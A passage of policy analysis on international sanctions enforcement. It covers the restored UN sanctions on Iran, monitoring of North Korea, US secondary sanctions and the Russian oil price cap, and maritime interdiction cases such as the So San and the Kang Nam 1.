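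The sanctions do not account for all the access that inspectors lost. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for safety during the June 2025 fighting, and Iran passed a law restricting cooperation before the Cairo talks. Inspectors have been unable to verify the stockpile since the strikes, which came two months before the European letter.

The period after February 2026 is even less useful for judging the sanctions. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of that month. Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, the main sea route out of the Persian Gulf, and the American navy blockaded Iranian ports. A ceasefire in April led to a memorandum of understanding in June, but fighting resumed soon afterwards. Bombing and a blockade would hide almost any effect of an arms embargo and an asset freeze. That leaves the five months from late September to late February for observing the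 effects of snapback, but Iran was then recovering from an earlier war and expecting another.

The evidence shows that the threat failed to get Iran to meet the Europeans' terms by the deadline, but not how much the restored sanctions hurt Iran or whether Iran would have behaved differently if Russia and China had applied them.

### Monitoring North Korea from outside the UN

After the vote in September 2025, Behnam Ben Taleblu, an Iran specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, told RFE/RL that he would judge snapback by whether the United States and Europe could recreate a panel of experts. Russia had ended the panel monitoring sanctions on North Korea in 2024 by vetoing the renewal of its mandate.

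A UN panel had monitored the sanctions on North Korea since 2009. In March 2024 Russia, which was using North Korean ammunition in Ukraine, vetoed the panel's renewal. China abstained, and the other thirteen members voted in favour. Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*, notes that the panel's last report described several Russian violations. The report also recorded that Russia had stopped publishing its trade figures in April 2022, which made its trade with North Korea harder to estimate. The panel closed at the end of April 2024, but every ban it had monitored stayed in force.

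In October that year eleven governments set up a replacement, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team. Its members are Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Britain and the United States. Its first report, in May 2025, covered military cooperation between North Korea and Russia. According to tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*, the team's October 2025 report described deep ties between North Korean hacking and organisations on the UN sanctions list.

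The third report, published in September 2026, covers North Koreans working abroad. In 2017, with Russian and Chinese votes, the Council banned states from letting North Koreans earn income on their territory and gave them until the end of 2019 to send such workers home. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team* gives the main estimates:

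| | North Korean workers |
| --- | --- |
| China | 20,000–70,000 |
| Russia | 15,000–30,000 |
| All countries | 35,600–101,280 |

The team suspects at least seventeen countries of hosting North Korean workers, but these ranges leave only about 600 to 1,300 workers outside China and Russia. It estimates that the workers earned $450 million to $800 million in 2025 and says North Korea confiscates nearly all their wages. It also found that North Koreans make military drones in Russian factories, and that Russia uses a special visa scheme to disguise workers as students. China sent home between 10,000 and 20,000 workers from 2023 to 2025, but about 10,000 new ones arrived in the year to January 2026.

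This is a lot of detail for a body with no UN mandate, but the wide ranges suggest that the estimates are uncertain. For China, the high estimate is three and a half times the low one. The team gets its information from member governments and public sources, according to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), and it could not independently verify everything it took from the media. Almost all the workers live in two countries that do not belong to the team.

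A UN panel might not have counted them much better, since it could not enter a Chinese factory uninvited either. But the Council had urged all states to give the panel information, and a government that ignored its letters was ignoring a UN body. The panel's Russian and Chinese experts could slow its work or press for softer wording, but their presence made the findings that remained harder to dismiss.

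The new team tried to make up for some of this by giving 35 countries advance notice of its findings about them and printing their substantive replies. North Korea still dismissed the report in a statement and denied that any third party may investigate its relations with other countries (*N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'*, The Korea Times, 2026). Russia and China could make the same objection more easily against the United States and ten of its partners than against a UN panel.

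For states that already want to enforce the sanctions, the team may be nearly as useful as the old panel. The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the team's members and the European Union issued a statement highlighting the team's findings and welcoming new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korean hacking and workers abroad. But the eleven governments do not treat the team as a full replacement. When they published the September report, they asked the Council to bring back the UN panel at its old strength.

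### The Iran committee without a chair

Russia and China stopped the monitoring of Iran without a veto by refusing to agree to a chair for the 1737 Committee, which in their view no longer exists. Council members normally settle the chairs of all their committees together, so the disagreement over one held up the rest. By August 2026, each month's Council president was still acting as caretaker for urgent committee business, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). This also slowed work on sanctions on other countries.

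The United States tried to get around this when it held the presidency in March. It took on the chair's functions, drafted the report that the committee must submit to the Council every ninety days, and put the subject on the month's programme. According to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026), Russia and China blocked the programme for the first part of the month and objected to the report, which needed the agreement of every committee member. They could not prevent the meeting, because the veto does not apply to a vote on the agenda. The Council met on 12 March, and again in June after another agenda vote of 11 to 2, but without a report from the committee.

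In April the two powers apparently opposed an American request to update entries on the sanctions list. They also rejected eight candidates whom the UN Secretariat had proposed for the panel of experts, diplomats told The National. By September, the committee had not met in the year since the Western powers declared it restored, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions committee paralyzed as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council*.

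The panel's mandate was due to expire at the end of that month. On 17 September the United States called a vote on renewing it for one year. Eleven members voted in favour, Pakistan and Somalia abstained, and Russia and China vetoed it. Russia's ambassador, Vasily Nebenzya, argued that the panel had no legal basis because the sanctions no longer existed.

Russia and China vetoed the renewal of a panel that had never had any members. Objections in the committee had already kept it from starting work, and had attracted far less attention than a public vote. If the two countries had let the renewal pass, they could have kept rejecting candidates for another year. Their veto mainly made their position explicit and ended any prospect of a compromise over who would serve on the panel.

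Jennifer Locetta, the American representative, accused Russia and China of hiding their own dealings with Iran. VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, carried the government's claims that Russia has repeatedly acquired short-range missiles from Iran and supplied it with attack helicopters in January 2026. JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel* reports that Mike Waltz, the American ambassador to the UN, told the General Assembly that his government had information about Russian fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles going to Iran in late 2025.

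If these claims are true, Russia is breaking the restored arms embargo. But the claims come from a government that was at war with Iran for part of the year, and its record on Iraqi weapons in 2003 gives others a reason to ask for proof. An expert panel could have examined serial numbers, flight records and wreckage. Without one, a government that doesn't want to confront Russia can say that nobody impartial has confirmed the transfers.

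The IAEA is still an independent source on Iran's nuclear programme. No country on its 35-member board has a veto, so the board was able to refer Iran to the Security Council in September 2026 by 23 votes to 3, with Russia and China voting against. This was the first such referral in twenty years. But the agency does not investigate arms shipments or frozen bank accounts, and it depends on Iran for access to nuclear sites.

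After the veto, France promised to look for ways to enforce the sanctions, and NDTV mentioned a team like the one for North Korea as one possibility. On 1 October Waltz announced that the United States would form a panel and invite other countries to join, but he did not explain how it would work. Such a team would be at a disadvantage compared with the North Korean one, because Russia and China deny that any UN sanctions on Iran exist, while they still accept that those on North Korea do, even if they tolerate violations.

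### What snapback saved

Snapback preserved the legal basis for sanctions by restoring the earlier resolutions. It also gave the Europeans a list of sanctioned people and companies, and a duty they could cite to other governments. Without it, Russia and China could have vetoed any new sanctions in 2025, and the Europeans would have had to act in their own name. The restored measures survived the veto of September 2026 because the sanctions themselves did not need renewal.

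The list is becoming outdated, however. Most of its names date from before the 2015 deal, and a sanctioned company can change its name or move its business to a new firm. The committee cannot add the new firm while Russia or China objects. The United States and the European Union can add it to their own lists, but those don't bind a bank in a third country. Exemptions also require the committee's approval, so a company with a legitimate reason to deal with someone on the list has nobody at the UN to ask for one.

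Snapback also can't make an unwilling government comply. Sedehi expects that some states will use the restored resolutions to justify restrictions on Iran, while many others may cite the legal dispute as a reason to do nothing. Most states in the first group would probably have imposed sanctions anyway, perhaps with more legal difficulty. Russia and China matter most for the arms embargo, because they are the most likely suppliers of the weapons it bans.

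The dispute over whether the sanctions exist continues. Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231* reports that Iran objected, in a letter of 2 December 2026, that the Secretary-General was still issuing reports under a resolution that had ended fourteen months earlier. By continuing to issue them, the UN Secretariat was in effect siding with the Europeans.

Lifting the sanctions is harder than restoring them was. One participant's complaint was enough to start their return, but the mechanism has no provision for lifting them if Iran changes course. In the Western view, that would take a new resolution, which the United States, Britain or France could veto. The American representative told the Council in September 2025 that the sanctions' return "does not preclude later removal through diplomacy". Iran would have to trust all three governments to vote for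 removal, or at least abstain, after it had made its concessions.

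## Control of markets as a substitute for other states' support

Snapback restored a legal duty to apply the UN sanctions, but Chinese banks and refiners answer to a government that denies the duty exists. The United States can still put pressure on such firms through the dollar. Most large banks need accounts at American banks to move dollars, and Washington can order those accounts closed without the consent of the foreign bank's government. A state that controls a technology or an insurance market can also pressure foreign companies directly. Whether this makes up for a major power's refusal to enforce sanctions depends largely on how much those companies would lose.

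### How a secondary sanction reaches a bank

Primary sanctions bind the sender's own citizens and companies and cover business that passes through its territory. Secondary sanctions are penalties on firms or banks of third countries for dealing with the target. In the American system they usually work like this:

1. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) puts a firm on its list of Specially Designated Nationals. American banks and companies then have to freeze the firm's property and stop dealing with it. In April 2026 OFAC listed a large refinery owned by Hengli Petrochemical, which it accused of buying billions of dollars' worth of Iranian oil. Hengli denies trading with Iran, according to Hindustan Times' *This sprawling Chinese refinery is bankrolling Tehran* (2026).

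2. A law or executive order lets the Treasury punish foreigners who do significant business with the listed firm. It can list them as well, or forbid American banks to hold accounts for them.

3. The Treasury warns the banks. NDTV's *China Invokes First-ever "Blocking Order" Against US Sanctions* describes an OFAC alert that April about dealings with small Chinese refineries. Washington also sent warning letters to two Chinese banks, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did not name.

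4. Each bank checks its customers against the list and compares what it earns from the listed firm with what it could lose.

5. The bank stops lending or closes the account. Shippers and suppliers make the same comparison, and some leave simply because the firm can no longer pay them.

The comparison in the fourth step is usually lopsided. Suppose a bank earns $2 million a year from a listed refiner and $1 billion a year from business that depends on dollars. It should drop the refiner if it thinks the chance of losing its dollar accounts is above 0.2%. If its own government would fine it $10 million for obeying foreign sanctions, that threshold rises only to 1.2%. But a bank that earns $10 million a year from dollar business should keep the refiner unless the chance is above 20%, and with the same fine it should keep the refiner even if it were certain to lose its dollar accounts.

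In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas pleaded guilty and paid about $8.9 billion for moving money through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba. This was a primary sanctions case, because the payments passed through New York, but other banks learned from it how much a mistake could cost them, and many now turn away customers they could legally keep.

Banks' caution weakens the sender's promise of relief. The United States lifted most of its secondary sanctions on Iran in January 2016, yet large European banks stayed away. Secretary of State John Kerry told bankers in London that May that legitimate business with Iran was allowed, and HSBC's chief legal officer replied in the *Wall Street Journal* that his bank had no intention of doing any. A target may therefore doubt that it will get much relief, even if the sender intends to keep its word.

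### Who controls the centre of a network

Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponized Interdependence*, explain why only a few states have this power. They describe the world economy as a set of networks in which some members, the hubs, have far more connections than others. Newcomers tend to connect to the hubs, and no member gains by leaving on its own, so the hubs keep growing and become hard to replace. In 1977 SWIFT, the bank messaging network, served about 500 firms in 22 countries. By 2016 it served about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries and carried over 6.5 billion messages a year.

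Companies built these hubs to save money, but a state with authority over a hub can use it for coercion. It can read the information that passes through, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury used subpoenas to get payment records from SWIFT, which kept a copy of its data in Virginia. A sender with records like these may be able to identify sanctions violators even if a major power has blocked the UN's investigators, but the sender may not want to show other governments the evidence.

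A state needs both legal or physical jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that can use it. The European Union had no equivalent of OFAC when Farrell and Newman wrote, and it could use SWIFT against a target only when its members agreed unanimously. If the hubs are spread over several jurisdictions, their governments have to cooperate. Some markets have no hub. Farrell and Newman give the example of oil, whose market is too diversified to have a single point of control.

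SWIFT has its headquarters near Brussels, so by this account Washington needed European help to cut Iran off. It got that help in 2012, when a US Senate committee backed sanctions on SWIFT itself and the EU then passed rules that forced SWIFT to disconnect Iranian banks. Farrell and Newman think the United States might have struggled to do this against concerted European opposition. In 2018 the EU did object, but SWIFT still disconnected important Iranian banks under threat of American sanctions, saying it was protecting the stability of the financial system.

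The condition about jurisdiction therefore seems too strict. SWIFT is based in Belgium, but it belongs to its member banks, which needed dollars, so Washington could influence it through an American hub. But the EU didn't punish SWIFT for complying, so the episode does not show which side SWIFT would have chosen if both had threatened comparable penalties.

### The Siberian gas pipeline

In the early 1980s the Soviet Union was building a pipeline to carry Siberian gas to Western Europe. It planned to export 40 billion cubic metres, and at least eight West European countries wanted some of the gas, according to The Spectator (1982). The pipeline needed large gas turbines to drive its compressors, and European firms built the turbines around rotors designed by General Electric.

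Poland's government declared martial law in December 1981. Ronald Reagan blamed Moscow and banned American sales for the pipeline, which stopped General Electric from shipping its rotors (Congressional Research Service, 1982). At the Versailles summit in early June 1982, he asked the allies to limit credit to the Soviet Union and tighten export controls, but got little of either, according to Bruegel, a research institute in Brussels. On 18 June he extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries of American companies and to foreign firms that made equipment under American licences. A former American official recalls in an oral history for ADST, an association that interviews diplomats, that this followed a "huge and bloody" debate inside the administration.

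Britain, France, Italy and West Germany all rejected the ban. The British government used a 1980 law to forbid four companies from complying, including John Brown Engineering, which had a contract for 21 turbines worth about £100 million. France ordered Dresser France, the subsidiary of a Texas company, to deliver its compressors, and the first left Le Havre on a Soviet freighter in August. Washington responded by cutting the defiant firms off from American oil and gas equipment. Reagan lifted the ban on 13 November, less than five months after extending it. The allies had agreed to study their trade policy towards the Soviet Union, though France denied being party to any deal. Soviet gas reached France through the new line in 1984.

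The American chokepoint was weak because the French firm Alsthom-Atlantique already had a licence to make the same rotors. Washington could slow the work but had little prospect of stopping it unless French companies obeyed. The penalty was also small compared with the contracts. A firm that defied Washington lost access to some American parts but kept its bank accounts and could still borrow. Meanwhile, its own government was ordering it to make a particular delivery and could take the legal blame for the order.

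Alliance politics may have mattered just as much. Reagan needed West European governments to accept new American missiles in 1983, and a long quarrel over turbines would not have helped. Riddle, an online journal about Russia, argues that Washington undermined its credibility by being reluctant to bear the cost of sanctions, since Reagan had lifted the embargo on grain, which American farmers wanted to sell. A larger penalty might have made the firms obey, but it would also have worsened the quarrel.

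### Iran and the European firms

A study of the pipeline dispute by Columbia University's Center on Global Energy Policy (2019) suggests that American and European agreement on sanctions in the following years may have been the exception. It broke down again in May 2018, when Donald Trump withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran and restored American sanctions, including those on foreign firms.

The EU reacted much as the four governments had in 1982. In August 2018 it extended its blocking statute, a 1996 regulation written mainly against American sanctions on Cuba, to cover the sanctions on Iran. The statute forbids European firms to comply with the sanctions without the European Commission's permission, bars European courts from recognizing foreign judgments based on them, and lets firms sue for damages.

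Most large firms left Iran anyway. The French oil company Total had signed a contract the year before to lead a gas project worth almost $5 billion. That May, it said publicly that it had spent less than €40 million on the project. American banks took part in more than 90% of Total's financing, Americans owned more than 30% of its shares, and it had over $10 billion invested in the United States. Total asked for an American waiver, did not get one, and withdrew.

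In a later court case, Telekom Deutschland had cancelled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank with a branch in Hamburg. The contracts brought in about €2,000 a month, while the Deutsche Telekom group earned roughly half its turnover in the United States. In December 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a German court could annul such a cancellation under the blocking statute, but had to weigh annulment against the losses the firm would suffer by keeping the contracts. German law allowed a fine of up to €500,000 for breaking the statute, but national authorities rarely punished anyone under it, and a fine of that size would not have changed Total's decision.

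Britain, France and Germany also tried to make trade with Iran possible without dollars. In January 2019 they set up INSTEX, the Instrument in Support of Trade Exchanges. A European company that bought Iranian goods would pay a European company that sold goods to Iran, and in Iran the importer would likewise pay the exporter, so no money had to cross the border. But this worked only if trade was roughly balanced. Europe had stopped buying Iranian oil, so there was little money in Europe to pay the exporters. INSTEX completed one transaction, in March 2020, for medical goods worth about €500,000. Its shareholders, by then ten European countries, closed it in 2023.

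Iran exported about 2.5 million barrels of oil a day in the spring of 2018. The United States gave eight buyers, including China and India, temporary permission to keep buying, but ended it in May 2019. By the second half of that year, exports had fallen by about four-fifths, to below 500,000 barrels a day by most estimates, even though every other party to the nuclear deal opposed the sanctions.

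The sanctions still did not get Iran to accept American terms. Washington had made twelve demands, including an end to enrichment and withdrawal from Syria. Iran began to exceed the deal's nuclear limits in July 2019. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines such control of networks by the bargaining advantage it gives. The American advantage over Iran was too small for demands of this size. Control of payments kept p high and L low in the compliance formula, but B was very large, and Iran had just seen Washington abandon the previous agreement.

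### Iran's Chinese customers

The oil trade then recovered through buyers with much less to lose. China alone bought about 1.4 million barrels a day from Iran in 2025 (Gornall 2026, *Is China learning to live without Iranian oil?*), more than half of what Iran had sold worldwide in early 2018.

Many of these buyers are "teapots", small independent refineries concentrated in Shandong province. They work on thin margins, and discounted Iranian, Russian and Venezuelan crude keeps them in business, according to analysts interviewed for *The shadowy network of Chinese oil refineries funding Iran* (McCarthy, Rebane and colleagues, 2026). China's three state oil companies have mostly avoided Iranian crude because they deal with Western banks. Al-Ahed News' *China Keeps Iranian Oil Flowing Despite New US Sanctions* reports that the teapots pay in yuan or cryptocurrency, and that tankers often transfer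 the cargoes to other ships near Malaysia, which hides the oil's origin. Al-Ahed News belongs to Hezbollah, Iran's ally in Lebanon, but this part of its account draws on New York Times reporting and fits what other outlets say.

Sanctions continued to hurt Iran financially after its oil sales recovered. At 1.4 million barrels a day, every $5 of discount per barrel costs Iran about $2.6 billion a year, and it can spend yuan less freely than dollars.

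In 2025 Washington began to sanction the refineries themselves, and by April 2026 it had listed five. On 2 May China's Commerce Ministry ordered Chinese firms to ignore those sanctions, using for the first time the blocking rules it had issued in 2021. But a few days earlier China's financial regulator had told the largest banks to pause new loans to the same five refineries, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *China asks banks to pause new loans to US-sanctioned refiners*. The banks could leave existing loans in place. Reuters, in a 2026 article with the same title, said it could not immediately verify the report. China's big state banks had, however, quietly complied with American sanctions before.

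If the report is right, Beijing publicly refused to apply the sanctions while protecting its banks from the consequences. It had done something similar by routing Iranian business through the Bank of Kunlun, a small bank that had little more to lose because the United States had sanctioned it in 2012. The new listings still made it harder for the refineries to take delivery of crude and forced them to sell products under other names, according to Reuters' *China’s Commerce Ministry blocks US sanctions against five refineries*.

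In August 2026 Washington sanctioned more than 60 brokers, firms and ships, but held back from sanctioning any major Chinese bank. Bessent said that quiet diplomacy worked better. Richard Nephew, who helped design Barack Obama's sanctions on Iran, gave a different explanation in interviews quoted by Al-Ahed News. American sanctions on the Russian aluminium company Rusal disrupted the world aluminium market in 2018, and he thinks sanctions on a major Chinese bank could do much wider damage. China can also restrict exports of rare earths, a group of metals that American manufacturers need. A major Chinese bank may reasonably conclude that it has almost no chance of being punished.

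The American naval blockade of Iran's ports had a greater effect on Iran's oil sales to China than the refinery listings did. *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reported in August that fewer cargoes reached the market and prices jumped after Washington reimposed the blockade on 13 July 2026. According to Gornall, China's purchases later fell almost to zero. Al-Ahed News reported in August that they had averaged 1.2 million barrels a day in 2026, but this figure probably includes the months before the blockade and oil already at sea. In November, Bloomberg's *China refiners turn to Iraqi oil* reported that the teapots were paying $11 to $13 a barrel above Brent, the main international benchmark, for Iraqi crude.

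### A price cap that the United States would not lower

For Russian oil, the United States was the power that declined to cooperate. The G7 countries, the EU and Australia had agreed in December 2022 that their companies could ship, insure or finance Russian crude only if it sold for $60 a barrel or less. The insurance clubs that cover about 90% of the world's ocean-going tonnage are mostly British and European, so the coalition expected Russia to need them. It wanted Russia to earn less but keep exporting, because a full embargo could have raised oil prices sharply.

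The EU lowered its price cap on Russian crude oil to $47.60 a barrel in September 2025 and to $44.10 in February 2026, under a formula that sets it 15% below the recent average price. Britain also adopted the lower caps, according to Babel's *From February 1, EU countries will not be able to buy Russian*. The United States kept its cap at $60.

The difference between the American cap of $60 and the lower European cap matters only when the price of Russian oil lies between them. Above $60, both caps forbid Western services, and below the European cap, both allow them. Between the two, the European cap still binds the European and British firms that provide most of these services. The American refusal to lower its cap did little to weaken enforcement, though it made the coalition look divided.

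The price was in that range when the first cut to the cap took effect, so September 2025 is a fair test. Urals, Russia's main export crude, averaged about $57 a barrel in both August and September, according to Russia's finance ministry. The lower cap had no visible effect. In late October the United States sanctioned Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil, which exposed their foreign customers and those customers' banks to secondary sanctions. Urals averaged about $45 in November and $39 in December, while Brent fell by much less.

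By 20 February 2026, Urals crude was selling in Russia's western ports at $30.62 below Brent, the widest discount since April 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Russian Oil Most Discounted Since 2023 on Western Sanctions* (2026). The discount had been roughly $12 before the American sanctions listings. A barrel cost $42.09 at the Baltic port of Primorsk, compared with the $59 Moscow had assumed in its budget. Bloomberg attributes the wider discount mostly to the American measures.

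Russia had evaded the cap mainly by using a shadow fleet of older tankers with obscure owners and little or no Western insurance. Investor.bg's *ЕС свали тавана на руския петрол до 44 долара за барел* cites an estimate that only 35% of the Russian oil sold complied with Western rules. A lower cap gives operators who already do without Western insurance no new reason to comply. It may even drive more sellers to the shadow fleet, because complying would cost them more.

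The war with Iran then raised oil prices, which outweighed most of these effects. Urals rose above $110 on 16 September 2026 (Reuters, *Urals Prices Fall to Lowest in Six Weeks at Russian Ports*, 2026). That November, the European Commission put Russia's crude export revenue for January to September at $102 billion, slightly more than in all of 2025. It estimated that without the cap Russia would have earned $30 billion more from seaborne crude and $10–15 billion more from refined products, and that the shadow fleet had probably cost Russia over $10 billion (Kyiv Independent, *EU report confirms Trump threw Russian energy sector an economic lifeline*, 2026). The Commission was assessing its own policy, and nobody can observe what Russia would have earned without the cap. But higher revenue alone doesn't show that the cap failed, since the war would have raised prices with or without it.

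The discount at Russian ports can also overstate how much buyers save, because they still have to pay for shipping. In early November 2026 the discount was back to $31 a barrel at Primorsk, when freight was very expensive. Kommersant's *Конкуренция разогнала дисконты* (2026) gives a price of $65.63 at Primorsk and $94.38 on delivery to western India, where Urals was only $2.25 cheaper than Brent. The difference of $28.75 is about what it cost to ship the oil. Indian refiners therefore saved very little, and most of the apparent discount went to the tankers' owners, some of whom may be Russian.

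American policy had also softened by then. Early in 2026 Trump removed an extra 25% tariff he had put on Indian goods because India bought Russian oil, and in the autumn he announced a deal to import Russian diesel into the United States. Members of Congress responded by warning American banks, ports and fuel distributors of the consequences of helping with the imports, according to MLex's *Banks, port authorities warned by US lawmakers about Russian diesel imports*. American authorities have ten years to bring a sanctions case, so a bank that relies on one president's permission has to consider how the next president might enforce the sanctions.

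### Why the outcomes differ

| Case | What the sender controlled | What a defiant firm risked | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Soviet pipeline, 1982 | A turbine design that a French firm could already use | American oil and gas equipment | Firms delivered, and Washington gave way |
| Iran, 2018–20 | Dollar payments | Its bank loans and its American business | European firms left, and oil exports fell by about four-fifths |
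| Iran's sales to China, to 2025 | Dollar payments | Little, for a small refiner paying in yuan | Much of the trade recovered |
| Lower European price cap, September 2025 | European and British shipping and insurance | Penalties at home, for European firms only | No visible effect on the price |
| American listing of Rosneft and Lukoil, October 2025 | Dollar payments | Access to dollars, for buyers and their banks | The discount more than doubled |

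European governments ordered their firms to defy Washington in both 1982 and 2018, but the firms obeyed only in 1982, so the orders alone cannot explain what the firms did. Between those years, the size of the American penalty changed far more than that of the European one. Firms in 1982 feared their own governments at least as much as the US Commerce Department, while Total in 2018 had no reason to worry about a European fine.

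How much the target's remaining customers depended on the sender's markets seems to explain most of what happened next. Sanctions drive away the firms with the most to lose, and the trade passes to firms like the teapots, China's small independent refineries, which the sender can hardly hurt. A campaign's effect in its first year may therefore be larger than its lasting effect. The sender can then threaten the banks and ports that serve those firms, but some of these banks and ports are so important that punishing them would hurt the sender too, and a major power is more likely to defend them.

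With so few cases, other explanations remain possible. Reagan cared more than Trump about good relations with Europe, and the price of Russian oil fell in late 2025 while oil prices were falling generally. But European firms and China's teapot refineries responded differently to the same American sanctions, and that difference is hard to explain any other way because Paris and Beijing both opposed the sanctions.

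### Substitutes for the sender's market

The main objection to using this power heavily is that it gives other states a reason to escape it. Farrell and Newman quote Vladimir Putin's warning in 2014 that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on" by pushing countries away from the dollar. They expect states to remain in a network only while they gain more than they lose from it. Following Drezner, they argue that defection by allies is the most likely way for America to lose control. Europe, unlike Iran, has the banks and regulators to build a rival hub.

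General substitutes have been slow to develop so far. INSTEX handled one payment in four years. According to the Bank for International Settlements, the dollar was on one side of 89% of all currency trades in April 2025, up slightly from three years earlier. In May 2026, China's own regulator apparently did not trust a blocking order to protect the country's largest banks.

A sanctioned state needs only enough ships, buyers and payment channels to carry its own trade, and these have grown much faster than any rival world currency. Iran's oil sales were recovering within about two years of their low point in 2019–20, and Russia moved much of its oil onto the shadow fleet within about two years of the first price cap. The dollar's share of world trade or reserves is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular embargo will hold. These arrangements cost the target money, but they make the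 next round of sanctions less effective because the ships and buyers are already in place.

States can also respond by building their own chokepoints. China had agreed to suspend its limits on rare-earth exports for one year, and the suspension was about to expire when Washington spared the Chinese banks in August 2026.

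## Stopping ships, protecting them and threatening the enforcers

China's small refineries have little to fear from the US Treasury, but their Iranian oil still has to reach them by sea, where a navy can stop it. Interdiction means stopping, searching or seizing goods on their way to or from the target. Sanctions make a trade more expensive, and they rely on many banks, shippers and customs officers to do so. A single warship can prevent a delivery altogether, though one opposing warship may be enough to protect it.

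In the compliance formula, interdiction works through q, the chance that the sender stops the act itself. In the earlier example, after the major power's refusal, the threat could outweigh a gain of at most 25, but the target expected to gain 40. If the sender's navy has a four-in-five chance of stopping the shipment, the target's expected gain falls to 8 and it complies. If an escort reduces that chance to one in five, the expected gain is 32 and the target defies the threat.

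The navy also has to patrol the routes that the sanctioned country uses. The Beira patrol kept oil out of one Mozambican port for nine years while Rhodesia got its fuel through others.

### When a warship may board

Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a ship on the high seas is subject only to the state whose flag it flies, and a foreign warship normally needs that state's consent to board. The United States has not ratified the convention but accepts these rules as customary law. Article 110 makes a few exceptions, including for ships suspected of piracy or slave trading. The most important exception for sanctions is for ships without a nationality. Tankers that carry sanctioned oil often lose their registration or invent one, and a ship that switches between two flags for convenience may be treated as having no nationality.

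The right to board a ship does not include a clear right to keep it. Article 110 lets officers check the ship's papers and then search the ship if they are still suspicious. American courts have long held that any state may exercise jurisdiction over a stateless ship, but many lawyers elsewhere want a further ground, such as an offence under the boarding state's own law.

| Where the ship is | Who may board it |
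| --- | --- |
| High seas, with a valid flag | A foreign warship, if the flag state consents |
| High seas, without a valid flag | Any warship, to check its nationality |
| A state's territorial waters | That state, within limits that protect passing ships |
| A port | The port state |
| Near a blockaded coast in wartime | The blockading navy, if the ship tries to get through |

The last row covers the American blockade of Iran in 2026. Blockade is a right of war, so Washington did not need China's consent to turn back a tanker bound for a Chinese refinery. But a sender can use this right only if it is at war or willing to start one.

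### The So San

In December 2002 the Spanish frigate *Navarra* stopped the *So San*, a cargo ship from North Korea, in the Arabian Sea. The ship flew no flag, and someone had painted over its name. It ignored warning shots, so Spanish marines boarded it from a helicopter. They found fifteen Scud missiles under sacks of cement.

Yemen's government said it had bought the missiles and wanted them. Two days after the boarding, the United States let the ship go. The White House explained that it had authority to stop and search the ship but no clear authority to seize the missiles, because no law barred Yemen from buying them. The UN did not ban North Korean missile exports until 2006. The United States also needed Yemen's help against al-Qaeda.

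No major power protected the *So San*, and the boarding went well. But it can have done little to deter North Korea's other customers, who learned that a legal sale might go ahead even after a successful search.

### The Proliferation Security Initiative

Partly because of this case, George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) in May 2003. Its members promise to stop shipments of weapons of mass destruction, missiles and related parts, using the legal powers they already have. Each can search ships under its own flag or in its own ports, and can refuse suspicious aircraft permission to cross its airspace. Members also share intelligence and practise boardings together. More than a hundred governments have endorsed the initiative, including Russia in 2004.

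The PSI creates no new right to board ships on the high seas, but the United States has made consent easier to get by signing boarding agreements with eleven states that register many foreign-owned ships. Under the agreement with Liberia, American officers may board a suspected ship if Liberia has not replied within two hours. Three of the signatories, Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands, register over 40% of the world's merchant tonnage.

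Sometimes a navy does not have to board a ship at sea because the owner cooperates. In October 2003 the German owner of the *BBC China*, at his government's request, sent the ship to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed centrifuge parts bound for Libya.

China has never joined the Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) and has questioned whether its interdictions are legal. So a cargo from North Korea can cross the land border into China, leave a Chinese port in a Chinese ship, or fly through Chinese airspace without giving any PSI member a right to inspect it. If the cargo later changes ships in Singapore or passes through another member's port, the authorities there can still search it. The initiative therefore works better against long routes with several stops than against trade between North Korea and China.

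### The Kang Nam 1

North Korea tested its second nuclear device in May 2009. China and Russia voted for the Security Council's response, Resolution 1874, which called on states to inspect suspicious North Korean cargoes on the high seas if the flag state agreed. A flag state that refused had to send the ship to a port for inspection. The resolution also banned states from refuelling suspect ships.

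A few days later the *Kang Nam 1* left the North Korean port of Nampo, and American officials suspected it was carrying arms to Myanmar. The destroyer USS *John S. McCain* followed it. Since the ship flew North Korea's flag, the Americans could not expect consent to board, and North Korea had said it would treat any interdiction as an act of war. They did not try to board. The ship turned round in late June and reached home in early July.

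The *Kang Nam 1* was a small, old ship that would probably have needed fuel on the way. Singapore, an obvious place to refuel, had said it would act if the ship arrived with a banned cargo. The destroyer was there mainly to make sure every port knew where the ship was. Nobody outside North Korea learned what the *Kang Nam 1* carried, so the voyage may have been a test, or the ship may have turned back for some other reason. But in 2011 another ship, the *Light*, which was suspected of carrying missile parts to Myanmar, also went home after an American destroyer followed it. Belize, its flag state, had consented to a boarding, but the North Korean crew refused, and the Americans did not force their way aboard.

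In these two cases the threat required ports that would turn a ship away, but not a Chinese warship or inspector. China's vote probably helped, because it gave governments in Southeast Asia a legal duty to cite.

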